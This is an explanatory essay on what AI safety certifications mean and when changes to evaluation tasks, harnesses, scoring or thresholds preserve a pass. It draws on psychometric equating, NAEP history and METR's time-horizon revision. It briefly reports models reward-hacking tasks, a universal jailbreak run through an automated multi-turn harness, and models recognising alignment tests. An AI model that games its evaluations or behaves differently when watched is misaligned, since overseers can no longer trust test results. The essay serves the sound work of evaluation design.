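# Which changes to AI safety evaluations preserve the meaning of a safety certification

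## What does an AI safety certification claim?

An AI safety certification is a statement that an AI system passed a test of whether it is dangerous. Most of these systems are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Around the time of a release, the developer or an outside organisation gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure what a model can do, for instance in hacking or biology, while others look for problematic behaviour such as lying or examine the developer's safety procedures. The tester's conclusion, such as "does not reach the threshold", is the verdict. A verdict counts here as a safety certification once an assessor issues it for others to rely on, whether as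 a formal certificate or as a determination in a published report.

Unlike a student taking a school exam, an AI system passes a test for a dangerous capability by doing badly. A missing tool, a tight time limit or a refusal to answer therefore makes a pass more likely, regardless of what the system could do under better conditions. If a system passes when its capability is at or above the dangerous level, the result is a false pass, which is the error that could do the most harm to someone who relies on the verdict.

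### One verdict, piece by piece

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer issues with a new model, and this one covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI determined that Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not (quoted in thezvi's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). High is the level just below Critical in OpenAI's in-house rules for dangerous capabilities. In full, the verdict on Sol has this form: this version of the system, with these safeguards, run in this way on these tasks and scored by this rule, stayed below this threshold, in the judgement of this assessor.

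The version matters because the two models came out together, under one name and one card, with opposite verdicts, so "GPT-6.2 is below High" would be false. Even the full product name can be too coarse, because the same product can be tested with different safeguards, which are the filters, monitors and trained refusals that a developer puts around or into a model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, worked on Astra before its release and received several variants built on the same checkpoint (the saved state of a trained model) with different protections. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the external biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same test.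 The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. Whether Astra refused therefore depended on the configuration, and for one kind of configuration the answer changed within the three weeks between SecureBio's first access and the release.

The assessor runs the system with a particular harness and budget. The harness is the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic. The budget is the number of attempts, the time and the amount of text (counted in tokens) that the model may use. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), guidance for outside testers dated May 29, reports that GPT-5.5 did better at cyberattacks on simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves relevant context during a long run. A tester whose harness lacked compaction would underestimate the model's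 ability to carry out such attacks. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a system's strongest performance, and a pass after weak elicitation provides little evidence of safety.

An evaluation's tasks, called its task suite, stand in for the construct, which is the capability or behaviour the test is meant to measure. The two can differ widely, because nobody can safely test a model by asking it to carry out a large-scale attack. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK AI Security Institute, describes using proxies for such capabilities and the need to validate them with domain experts. The institute also found that performance varies greatly across areas of cyber work, so a low score in one area does not show how much the system would help in another. A verdict of "weak at hacking" that omits the task suite therefore claims more than the assessor found.

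Tests can also suffer from contamination, which means that test tasks, answers or close variants are in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. Assessors guard against this with a held-out set of tasks, which they keep from the developer and out of training data. In a test of dangerous capability, leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, so it may fail when it should pass. Contamination can instead make a model look safer than it is in a test of good behaviour, because a model trained on the test requests can learn to refuse those and little else.

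A change in the scoring rule alone can roughly halve a result. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, initially estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut instead of doing the work. Disallowing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI. If the danger threshold were eight hours, the same runs would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

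The threshold is the level, expressed as a score or in words, at which the verdict changes. OpenAI placed both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity and at High for biology and chemistry, and it used separate sets of evaluations for High and Critical biological capability. Readers can't interpret "stayed below the threshold" without knowing which level and which domain it refers to.

The last part of the evaluation protocol is the assessor. OpenAI made the determination on Sol, its own product. Thresholds written in words need interpretation, and informed readers can disagree. On biology, for example, thezvi doubts that the models deserve the Critical designation but is not confident that they don't. An outside assessor sees only what the developer's access and schedule allow. The evaluation protocol therefore consists of the tasks, the way of running the system, the scoring, the threshold,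 and the assessor with a given level of access. The object under test is the version of the system and its safeguards.

### Three kinds of claim

An evaluation protocol can be sound for one purpose and useless for another. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes claims about capability under strong elicitation, claims about the robustness of safeguards, and claims that compare systems, and it recommends a different harness for each. OpenAI has a stake in this advice because it asks outside testers to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. The distinction is still valid because the three kinds of claim fail in different ways.

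A claim about capability under strong elicitation is that a system can do a certain type of task when the tester gives it the best credible setup. In the UK institute's work on simulated network attacks, for example, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget tried. OpenAI advises reporting such a result as a lower bound. One success is enough to show that a model *can* do something, but a safety verdict usually requires evidence that it cannot. Failed attempts support that conclusion only to the extent that the tester elicited the model's full capability. A lower bound below the threshold is therefore poor evidence for a pass, because the model's true capability may exceed the threshold.

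A claim about safeguard robustness covers both the safeguards and the attackers they are supposed to stop. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past a model's safeguards across many requests. They used Codex to build a custom harness that automatically applied the pattern, over many turns, to the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. A tester who had tried only simple prompts could have reported that the safeguards held, which would have been true only of amateur attackers. Testing a claim about expert misuse requires expert attackers with a stated budget.

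To compare systems, a tester tries to keep everything else the same. METR uses one task suite, one scoring method and a small set of standard harnesses for all the models in a batch of estimates. When it enlarged the suite and moved to new testing software for its Time Horizon 1.1 update, it reported the change and reran older models under the new setup, a practice known as backfill. A standard harness may leave out a feature that one model needs, so a fair comparison can understate what each model can do.

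Readers easily confuse these claims. In spring 2026 investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that they got past the safeguards of all four in less than 12 hours of testing and obtained information usable for an attack. The results don't show which platform did worst, because two faced a scenario with an explosive device and the other two an attack on the electrical grid. Anthropic objected that the results were a snapshot, came from too few trials to be statistically significant and could not be used to rank the platforms, and GAO accepted all three points. The finding that someone can get past these safeguards holds despite these limits.

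OpenAI's scheme excludes a large class of claims, those about misalignment, which concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. These claims are harder to assess because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead developers to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% in the counterfactual samples, so its good behaviour may be weaker evidence than it appears of how it acts when unobserved.

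### What exists in place of a certificate of safety

For frontier models, the closest thing to a certification is the developer's own verdict. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026) reports that much of the testing remains inside the companies. Outsiders also contribute evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) has sections on alignment tests by the UK institute and by Apollo, but OpenAI writes the report.

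Government institutes test models too. According to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Independent evaluators such as SecureBio and METR also publish reports. Evaluators told NPR that there are no common standards for how independent evaluators work with companies or what their reports must contain. Several organisations have, however, voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions.

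Formal certificates do exist, for narrower things. On October 14, 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three schemes, which Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes:

- an assessment of high-risk biometric systems, such as remote identification and emotion recognition, under the procedure in the EU's AI Act. It runs as a pilot, because BSI does not yet have the official designation (as a "notified body") that it needs to issue the regulatory certificate;
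- performance tests of finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots, for qualities like correct answers, factual consistency and toxicity;
- an assessment of how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, which ends in a certificate and a BSI Mark of Trust.

None of the three assesses whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. In January 2026, BSI awarded iVolution a mark under its performance service. BSI's *iVolution is one of first globally to earn an AI Performance Mark* (2026) says that the company's models and datasets are "performing as reported", so the mark certifies the accuracy of the company's account. It adds that users can therefore trust the safety and security of the products, but accurate reporting is not enough to establish that.

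As of early December 2026, no public authority in the American or European arrangements described in these sources certifies frontier models as safe. In the United States, the executive order of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days of access before release and uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order creates no licence or pre-clearance. The criteria are secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the framework it finalised in August. Six companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their agreement would add private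 assessors but no public certificate.

California comes closest to an official AI safety certification, at least on paper. Under SB 813, signed on September 9, 2026, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" to assess AI risks, and the rules for designation are due by January 1, 2028. The state would vouch for the assessor, but the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) rules out reading it as a state recommendation or endorsement of a model. Participation is voluntary for developers. The European Union requires third-party assessments for some high-risk products before they can be sold, but the AI Act only recommends outside evaluators for large model developers, as NPR reports.

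The UK's AI Security Institute has explained why a tester might decline to certify AI systems. In *Early lessons*, written after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to serve as certification. By certification it meant confident assurance that a particular system is safe, which is a stronger claim than a finding that one version stayed below one threshold. The institute still valued evaluations as a snapshot of capabilities and vulnerabilities and as a check on companies' claims, but it said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out everything a model can do.

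Models have changed a great deal since that judgement was made about two years ago, but opinion elsewhere has shifted little. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a column of August 2026, says there is little expectation that anyone can truly certify a model as safe. After the six companies signed their accord with the White House in late September, both developers and outside evaluators told NPR that the science falls far short of ensuring that AI systems always behave as people intend.

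### This year's pass and last year's

People still have to act on these limited verdicts, and they read them in sequence. Suppose a regulator takes some comfort from the finding that GPT-6.2 Sol does not reach High, and a year later OpenAI publishes the same sentence about Sol's successor. In between, OpenAI may have repaired faulty tasks, adopted a better harness or reworded the threshold. The regulator needs comparability, which means that any difference between two results comes from the systems and not from the test. An assessor who has changed a test can try to restore comparability by backfill or by linking, which uses shared tasks or shared test-takers to convert results from one version to the scale of another. The regulator cannot tell from the two identical sentences whether anyone did so.

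An unchanged score doesn't necessarily mean that a certification has kept its meaning. OpenAI reported that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor. Thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time and interprets the similar scores as a decline.

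## What must stay fixed for two passes to mean the same thing?

When two versions of a test give the same verdict, a regulator has to decide how much the versions can differ before the verdicts stop being equivalent. The problem is much older than AI. Physicists measuring length kept the procedure fixed, school examiners comparing reading scores kept the construct being measured fixed, and factory inspectors checking batches of fuses kept the risk of a wrong decision fixed.

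### Keeping the procedure

The strictest answer comes from the physicist Percy Bridgman. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he argued that a scientific concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", a view philosophers call operationalism. Length was one of his main examples. A surveyor can measure a field by laying a rod end to end or by sighting along beams of light, while an astronomer can use only light. Bridgman held that rod and light measurements define two different concepts. People may use one word for both because the results agree wherever both methods apply, but that agreement is an experimental finding and may fail outside the tested range.

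Physicists had long assumed that two distant events either happen at the same time or don't, regardless of how anyone checks. Einstein asked what procedure would settle the question and showed that the answer depends on the observer's motion. From this, Bridgman concluded that when a concept means more than the operations used to measure it, a mistake in it can go unnoticed for a long time.

This argument suits AI evaluation fairly well, because evaluators can observe a model's hacking ability only by running the model on some tasks in some harness. When METR disallowed reward hacking, its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon roughly halved. An operationalist would say the two estimates measure different quantities, and would ask anyone who disagreed for an experiment connecting them. Operationalism puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a changed test still measures the same thing,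 and a cautious regulator would want it there.

Taken literally, however, the rule would void a certification whenever someone corrected a spelling mistake in a prompt. It also leaves open what counts as the same procedure. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, issued guidance called *Best Practice*. It points out that a model's outputs vary even with the randomness setting at zero, and that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. To decide which of these differences matter, an assessor must already have some idea of what the test is for.

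The same question can also come to measure something different. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes a question about acid rain that appeared in four US national science assessments between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, presumably because the news covered acid rain more and not because pupils had learned more science. Physicists, by contrast, have replaced their instruments many times but still speak of the same quantities.

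### Keeping the construct

School examiners can't keep their questions fixed, because pupils pass them on. To deal with this, the designers of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test for American recruits in the First World War, assigned questions at random to several alternate forms. They then tried out the forms to see how hard each was, dropped some, and treated scores on the rest as interchangeable. Later testers added a statistical adjustment, called equating, for the remaining differences in difficulty. Moses (2025) explains in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* that successful equating lets people use scores from either form interchangeably for any purpose. Weaker kinds of linking only make scores comparable for a particular group, or predict one score from another.

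On this view, every task may change as long as the construct doesn't. This is appealing because it matches what people want from a certification. A regulator wants to know whether the model could help someone break into a power company, rather than how it does on forty particular hacking tasks.

The tasks may change, but only under strict conditions. The psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland set five requirements for treating two test forms as interchangeable. *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a critique of their work, lists these requirements, and each has a counterpart in AI evaluation.

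Both versions of an evaluation must measure the same construct. If an assessor replaces short hacking puzzles with attacks on a simulated company network, both suites may be labeled "cyber", but the new one also requires planning over many steps. A score on the puzzles therefore cannot be converted into a score on the network attacks.

The forms must be equally reliable, meaning that scores would vary by the same amount if each form were repeated. An AI evaluation becomes less reliable when the assessor saves money by cutting the number of tasks or attempts per task. Moses also requires reliability to be high, because two equally erratic tests are both uninformative.

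The conversion between the old and new suites must be symmetrical, so that converting a score to the new scale and back returns the original score. Predicting one score from the other by ordinary regression does not meet this condition, because regression pulls predictions towards the average. Suppose a group of models averages 50 points on both suites, with a standard deviation of 10 on each and a correlation of 0.8 between them, and that a score of 30 or less is a pass. Regression converts 30 on the old suite to 34 on the new one, and 34 back to 37.2. An assessor who carried the pass mark over this way would unintentionally loosen it at every revision.

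Equity, the fourth requirement, means that test-takers at any level of ability have no reason to prefer one form of the test over another. The Center for Assessment's *A Matter of Indifference* (2019) says that two pupils' results should support the same inferences if their scaled scores are the same, even if they answered almost entirely different questions. In AI testing, the developer is the one who may have a preference. If a developer whose model is close to the threshold would prefer last year's version of the test, the two versions are not equitable, and a developer allowed to choose will presumably pick the version its model is more likely to pass.

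Finally, the conversion should be the same whichever group of test-takers the assessor uses to derive it, a property called population invariance. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) introduced two measures of how far a conversion differs between subgroups. For AI, the subgroups could be different companies' models, or older models and newer ones that reason at length before answering. An assessor who derives a conversion from last year's models and applies it to this year's assumes that it still holds.

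Moses's current list has a sixth requirement, equal conditions of administration and measurement. In AI evaluation, that would cover the harness, the budget and the safeguards, so the construct view would include much of Bridgman's answer.

Few pairs of tests could satisfy all of this exactly. Frederic Lord, another psychometrician, argued in 1980 that equating is possible only if two forms are perfectly reliable or strictly parallel. No test is perfectly reliable, and scores on strictly parallel forms need no conversion. In *Lord's Equity Theorem Revisited*, van der Linden identifies a faulty assumption in Lord's proof but accepts the theorem. He also shows that if the problem is relaxed modestly, any two forms that measure the same ability can be equated. In practice, testers often settle for a weaker equity, which requires only that test-takers of equal ability have the same expected average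 score on both forms.

*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement* makes a more basic criticism, that Dorans and Holland's article doesn't use fundamental measurement theory. This criticism has some merit for AI, because requirements for two tests of one construct don't establish that "ability to assist with a biological attack" is one construct.

### The reading scores of 1986

A well-known warning about changing a test comes from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American pupils since 1969. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) reports that the reading scores of 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to drop substantially between 1984 and 1986, while those of 13-year-olds rose slightly.

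Rothman (1988) reports in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that NAEP's officials did not believe the drop in reading scores, because the other tests in the same battery looked normal and neither commercial test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar fall. They held the results back and looked for a cause, such as errors in the sampling or the statistics. They also considered whether scores had fallen because some pupils took the test on the day the space shuttle Challenger exploded, but none of these explanations accounted for the drop.

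A panel appointed by the US Education Department then reviewed what had changed. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that the 1986 test took place 22 days earlier than the 1984 one and asked pupils more background questions. The panel thought such changes might have hurt weaker pupils most. It also suspected the 1984 scores were too high, because tougher graduation rules might have led some weak 17-year-olds to drop out, raising the average of those who stayed. One of the 15 members, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented. She held that the decline was real and that changes in teaching, such as the move away from phonics, could explain it.

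Beaton and colleagues ruled out faulty sampling and scaling but concluded that nobody could estimate the effect of the procedural changes from the data they had. So in 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils. *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) attributed the steep declines mainly to the different context in which pupils had met the 1984 questions in 1986. *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990) reports that, even after this analysis, average proficiency fell slightly at all three ages in 1986 and was back at its 1984 level by 1988. The NAEP report called these results "not fully understood" and advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." NAEP again left the 1986 figures out of its trends.

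The construct and the questions used for the comparison had stayed the same, so an examiner who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. According to NAEP's *Context Effects*, changes in the surrounding questions and in time pressure can introduce unacceptably large errors when testers are trying to measure small changes. The distortion also differed by age group. The first analysis showed a slight rise for 13-year-olds and a steep fall for the other two groups, while the later one showed a slight fall for all three. If both analyses are right, the new context raised the 13-year-olds' scores and lowered the other groups' scores, so no single correction would have repaired the trend.

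A similar accident in a test of dangerous capability would be harder to catch. NAEP's officials looked for a fault because the low scores were bad news, but nearly everyone involved in a bioweapons test would welcome low scores. If a new harness lowered the scores, the assessor would have much less reason to suspect the harness.

NAEP responded by splitting its programme. Kolen explains that one version keeps the same booklets and procedures to show long-term trends. The main version may change with the curriculum, and it tracks trends only over periods when its procedures stay comparable. New contract terms also required extensive field tests of any design change before it took effect.

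### Keeping the risk of error

Factory inspectors have aimed only to limit the risk of wrong decisions. A buyer of fuses can't test every fuse, because the test destroys it. In the 1920s Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests a sample and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a stated number of defective items. The buyer and seller agree on the buyer's risk of accepting a bad batch and the seller's risk of having a good one rejected. The inspector may then change the sample size or the instrument as long as neither risk goes up.

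The argument for this answer is that people use certifications to make decisions, so they need to know how often a certification will be wrong. Educational testers take a similar approach when a test has a pass mark. Moses writes that monitoring for professional licensing exams would likely concentrate on the distribution of passes and fails and on the accuracy of classification near the pass mark.

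A small calculation shows how much can change while the pass rule stays the same. Suppose an assessor has a system attempt a dangerous task several times and passes the system if it succeeds in at most 20% of attempts. A dangerous system has a 50% chance of succeeding at each attempt, and a safe one has a 10% chance. If the attempts are independent, the probability of exactly *k* successes in *n* attempts is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is the chance of success at each attempt and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. With ten attempts, the rule allows up to two successes, so the dangerous system passes with probability (1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024, or about 5.5%.

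| Attempts | Successes allowed | Dangerous system passes | Safe system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 (20%) | 18.8% | 92% |
| 10 | 2 (20%) | 5.5% | 93% |
| 20 | 4 (20%) | 0.6% | 96% |
| 5 | 0 | 3.1% | 59% |
| 9 | 1 (highest number within 20%) | 2.0% | 77% |
| 20 | 2 (10%) | 0.02% | 68% |

Tests with 5, 10 and 20 attempts could all be reported as "passes at 20% or below", yet the dangerous system passes the 5-attempt test about thirty times as often as the 20-attempt test. A pass therefore means something different on each test. Comparing average scores wouldn't reveal this, because the dangerous system averages 50% whatever the number of attempts. The tests meet the weaker form of equity but are not equally reliable.

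The safe system has nearly the same chance of passing each of these three tests, so a developer with a safe product would have little reason to object to cutting the attempts from twenty to five. The person relying on the pass bears nearly all of the added risk.

An assessor who can run only five attempts can still lower the false-pass rate to 3.1% by allowing no successes, but about two in five safe systems will then fail. Dropping one crashed run out of ten also makes the test stricter, because the 20% limit then allows only one success instead of two. The safe system's chance of passing falls from 93% to 77%.

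These figures depend on the success rate at which the assessor considers a system dangerous. If a system that succeeds in 30% of its attempts counted as dangerous, it would still pass the ten-attempt test 38% of the time. The figures also assume that attempts are independent. If a system always succeeds at half of all relevant tasks and always fails at the rest, an assessor who picks one task at random and repeats it ten times will wrongly pass the system half the time. Repeating the task a hundred times would not lower that rate.

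The more serious weakness is that the calculation covers only chance variation between attempts. Suppose a poor harness holds the dangerous system down to a 10% success rate during the test. It then passes exactly as often as the safe system, and going from ten attempts to twenty raises the chance of a false pass from 93% to 96%. Unlike a fuse, an AI system can perform differently depending on the tester's tools, and weak elicitation may well be a larger source of false passes than chance. An error rate calculated from the number of attempts alone can therefore be badly wrong, and an assessor needs evidence about the construct and the procedure to know whether it is.

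### A working criterion

Each answer fails when applied alone. Freezing the procedure rules out harmless repairs, keeping the construct unchanged was not enough for NAEP, and an error rate means little if the test no longer brings out the capability. Together, they give a working criterion: **a change preserves the meaning of a pass if the claim is the same and the chance of a false pass is no higher**. This criterion is derived here and is not an established standard.

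"The same claim" means the same construct, the same dangerous level and the same kind of conclusion about the system. A finding about capability under strong elicitation can't replace a finding about safeguards. "No higher" has to hold for every system at or above the dangerous level, including one that only just reaches it, because that system is usually the most likely to pass. Following Bridgman, the burden of proof lies with whoever made the change. If nobody has compared the two versions, the assessor should say that it isn't known whether the pass still means the same thing.

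The criterion deliberately applies only to passes, so a stricter test can meet it and still make a fail less informative. For example, if the test allows two successes in twenty attempts instead of two in ten, the dangerous system passes only about once in 5,000 tests, and anyone who relied on the old pass can rely on the new one. But the safe system now fails 32% of the time, up from 7%. A fail used to be about 13 times as likely from the dangerous system as from the safe one, and is now only about 3 times as likely. A regulator who counted fails from year to year could mistake the tougher test for a rise in dangerous systems.

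"Stricter" here means less likely to pass a dangerous system. Harder tasks lower the system's score, which makes the test easier to pass unless the assessor also lowers the pass mark.

A low false-pass rate does not by itself make a pass good evidence of safety. An assessor who passed one system in fifty by lottery would have a false-pass rate of only 2%, but the passes would be worthless. The criterion therefore works only for tests that still pass safe systems much more often than dangerous ones. If a revision lowers both pass rates but lowers the rate for safe systems by a larger proportion, a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety even though false passes are rarer.

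The probability that a passing system is dangerous depends partly on what share of the tested systems are dangerous, so a reader can't infer it from the false-pass rate alone. With the ten-attempt test, about 0.6% of passing systems are dangerous if one in ten of those tested is, and about 5.6% if half are.

Official guidance so far makes a simpler distinction, between running a model and scoring its outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria, rubrics and graders, so that differences in results reflect the outputs and not the grading. How strictly to standardise the way the model is run, including prompts and settings, depends on the purpose. Evaluators should hold prompts and settings constant when testing whether a specific prompt works better for a specific model, but when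 measuring what a model is capable of, they should look for the conditions that produce its best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about another.

The guidance largely agrees with the criterion. Two capability verdicts can rest on different prompts and still support the same claim if the assessors elicited both models equally well. This is difficult to check, and the guidance asks evaluators to record each adjustment, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The guidance and the criterion disagree when an assessor discovers that a grader has been marking successful attacks as failures. Correcting the grader makes false passes rarer, which preserves the worth of future passes, but new scores can't be compared with old ones until someone regrades the old outputs.

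The guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards and of what a model tends to do, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents (models that use tools over many steps). Much of the evidence behind the verdicts on frontier models comes from these three kinds of test.

It also recommends numbering versions of evaluations, with a new major version for a significant design change and a new patch version for a bug fix. Readers can then trace a result to the exact test that produced it. But the type of version change doesn't indicate how much the chance of a false pass has changed, because a one-line fix to a grader can affect that chance more than a complete redesign of the tasks.

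## What happens to a verdict when the tasks are changed?

An assessor can repair or remove a broken task to correct a mistake in the task suite, add tasks of the same kind to make the result more precise, or add harder or different tasks once the old ones become too easy. Any of these changes can reverse the verdict on a system that has not changed.

### Broken tasks

Broken tasks are common even in well-known test sets. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected errors in 42% of the problems in its mathematics test FrontierMath, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed to solve in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. At least 59.4% of the 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set,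 and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362.

A check that rejects correct answers makes a system look weaker than it is, so in a test of dangerous capability it makes a false pass more likely. Under the earlier rule, a system passes if it succeeds in at most 20% of attempts, which means at most four successes on a test of twenty separate tasks. A dangerous system that solves each task with a probability of 50% passes 0.6% of the time. If three of the twenty tasks, roughly the proportion in OpenAI's audit, have checks that reject every answer, the system can succeed on only seventeen, and its chance of passing rises to 2.5%.

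Repairing the three tasks brings the figure back to 0.6%. Removing them also gives about 0.6% if the limit stays at 20%, which now allows three successes in seventeen tasks. However, a safe system with a 10% success rate then passes 92% of the time instead of 96%. Removal works this well only if the three tasks resembled the rest. If they were the only ones that involved breaking into a network, the suite no longer tests for that, and the safety claim covers less.

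Repairing a task also casts doubt on passes that the assessor has already issued. The assessor can regrade the stored outputs if only the check was wrong, but has to run the system again if the instructions were wrong, because the stored outputs don't show what it would have done with clear ones.

Some repairs lower scores instead, which makes a pass more likely because a model passes by scoring below the pass mark. One example is closing a shortcut that let a model get credit for a task without doing the work. The old score overstated what the model had done, but a pass mark chosen with those inflated scores in mind may now be too lenient.

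### From Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1

METR's revision of its time horizon suite in January 2026 combined all these kinds of change, and METR published enough data to trace their effects. To compute a time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the model on each task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and fits a curve for the chance of success. If *p* is that chance and *t* is the human time for the task, the curve is

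log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*,

where α and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, which is 2^(α/β). Adding long tasks therefore doesn't automatically lower a model's horizon, as it would lower a plain percentage score. On the other hand, METR can change a horizon without running the model again, simply by revising its estimate of how long the tasks take people.

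METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. Of the updated tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new human completion time and 13 got both. The updates and removals mostly dealt with confusing descriptions, scoring errors and tasks that were easy to reward-hack. The new tasks all came from HCAST, a collection that had already supplied part of the old suite, and they had since passed METR's quality checks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31, compared with 6 of the earlier 14, and relied on estimates for the others.

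METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had horizons under the old version. Some of the others were no longer publicly available. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the software that lets a model use tools, and other models had been too far behind the frontier at release to affect the trend. The seven models for which METR's comparison lists both estimates moved as follows, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

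| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 [2.5 to 10.3] | 3.5 [1.6 to 6.9] | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 [4.0 to 16.1] | 3.6 [1.6 to 7.5] | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 [28 to 94] | 60 [32 to 106] | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 [44 to 144] | 101 [58 to 170] | +18% |
| o3 | 94 [48 to 165] | 121 [74 to 201] | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 [68 to 281] | 214 [117 to 480] | +55% |
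| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 [110 to 1,268] | 320 [170 to 729] | +11% |

The additional tasks made the results more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times the estimate before the tasks were added and 2.3 times the estimate after.

Progress looked faster because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of the frontier horizon fell from 165 days to 131. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR calculated it using the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the trend line combines results from two versions of the test.

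METR had also changed its testing software, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. If it had only published the new estimates, nobody could have told which change had moved them. So METR ran five models on the old tasks in both systems, and three of those on the new tasks in both as well. For those three, the horizons in minutes were:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
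|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, and METR concluded that Vivaria's prompts and tools had probably drawn slightly better performance from them. On the new tasks, the two software systems gave nearly the same horizons. METR attributes most of the overall change to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small share to the software. The figures for o3 support this, but they also show why an assessor can't simply add up the effects of two changes. Switching software lowered o3's horizon by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones, though that difference may well be noise.

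METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. It considered the new suite an improvement overall and worth a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". That is a reasonable trade for a research group tracking a trend, but anyone who had attached a threshold to the old quantity would have to check whether the threshold still meant the same thing. The new tasks looked like the same kind as the old ones because they came from a collection METR was already using, and METR found the difference only by running old models on them.

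### One model, two verdicts

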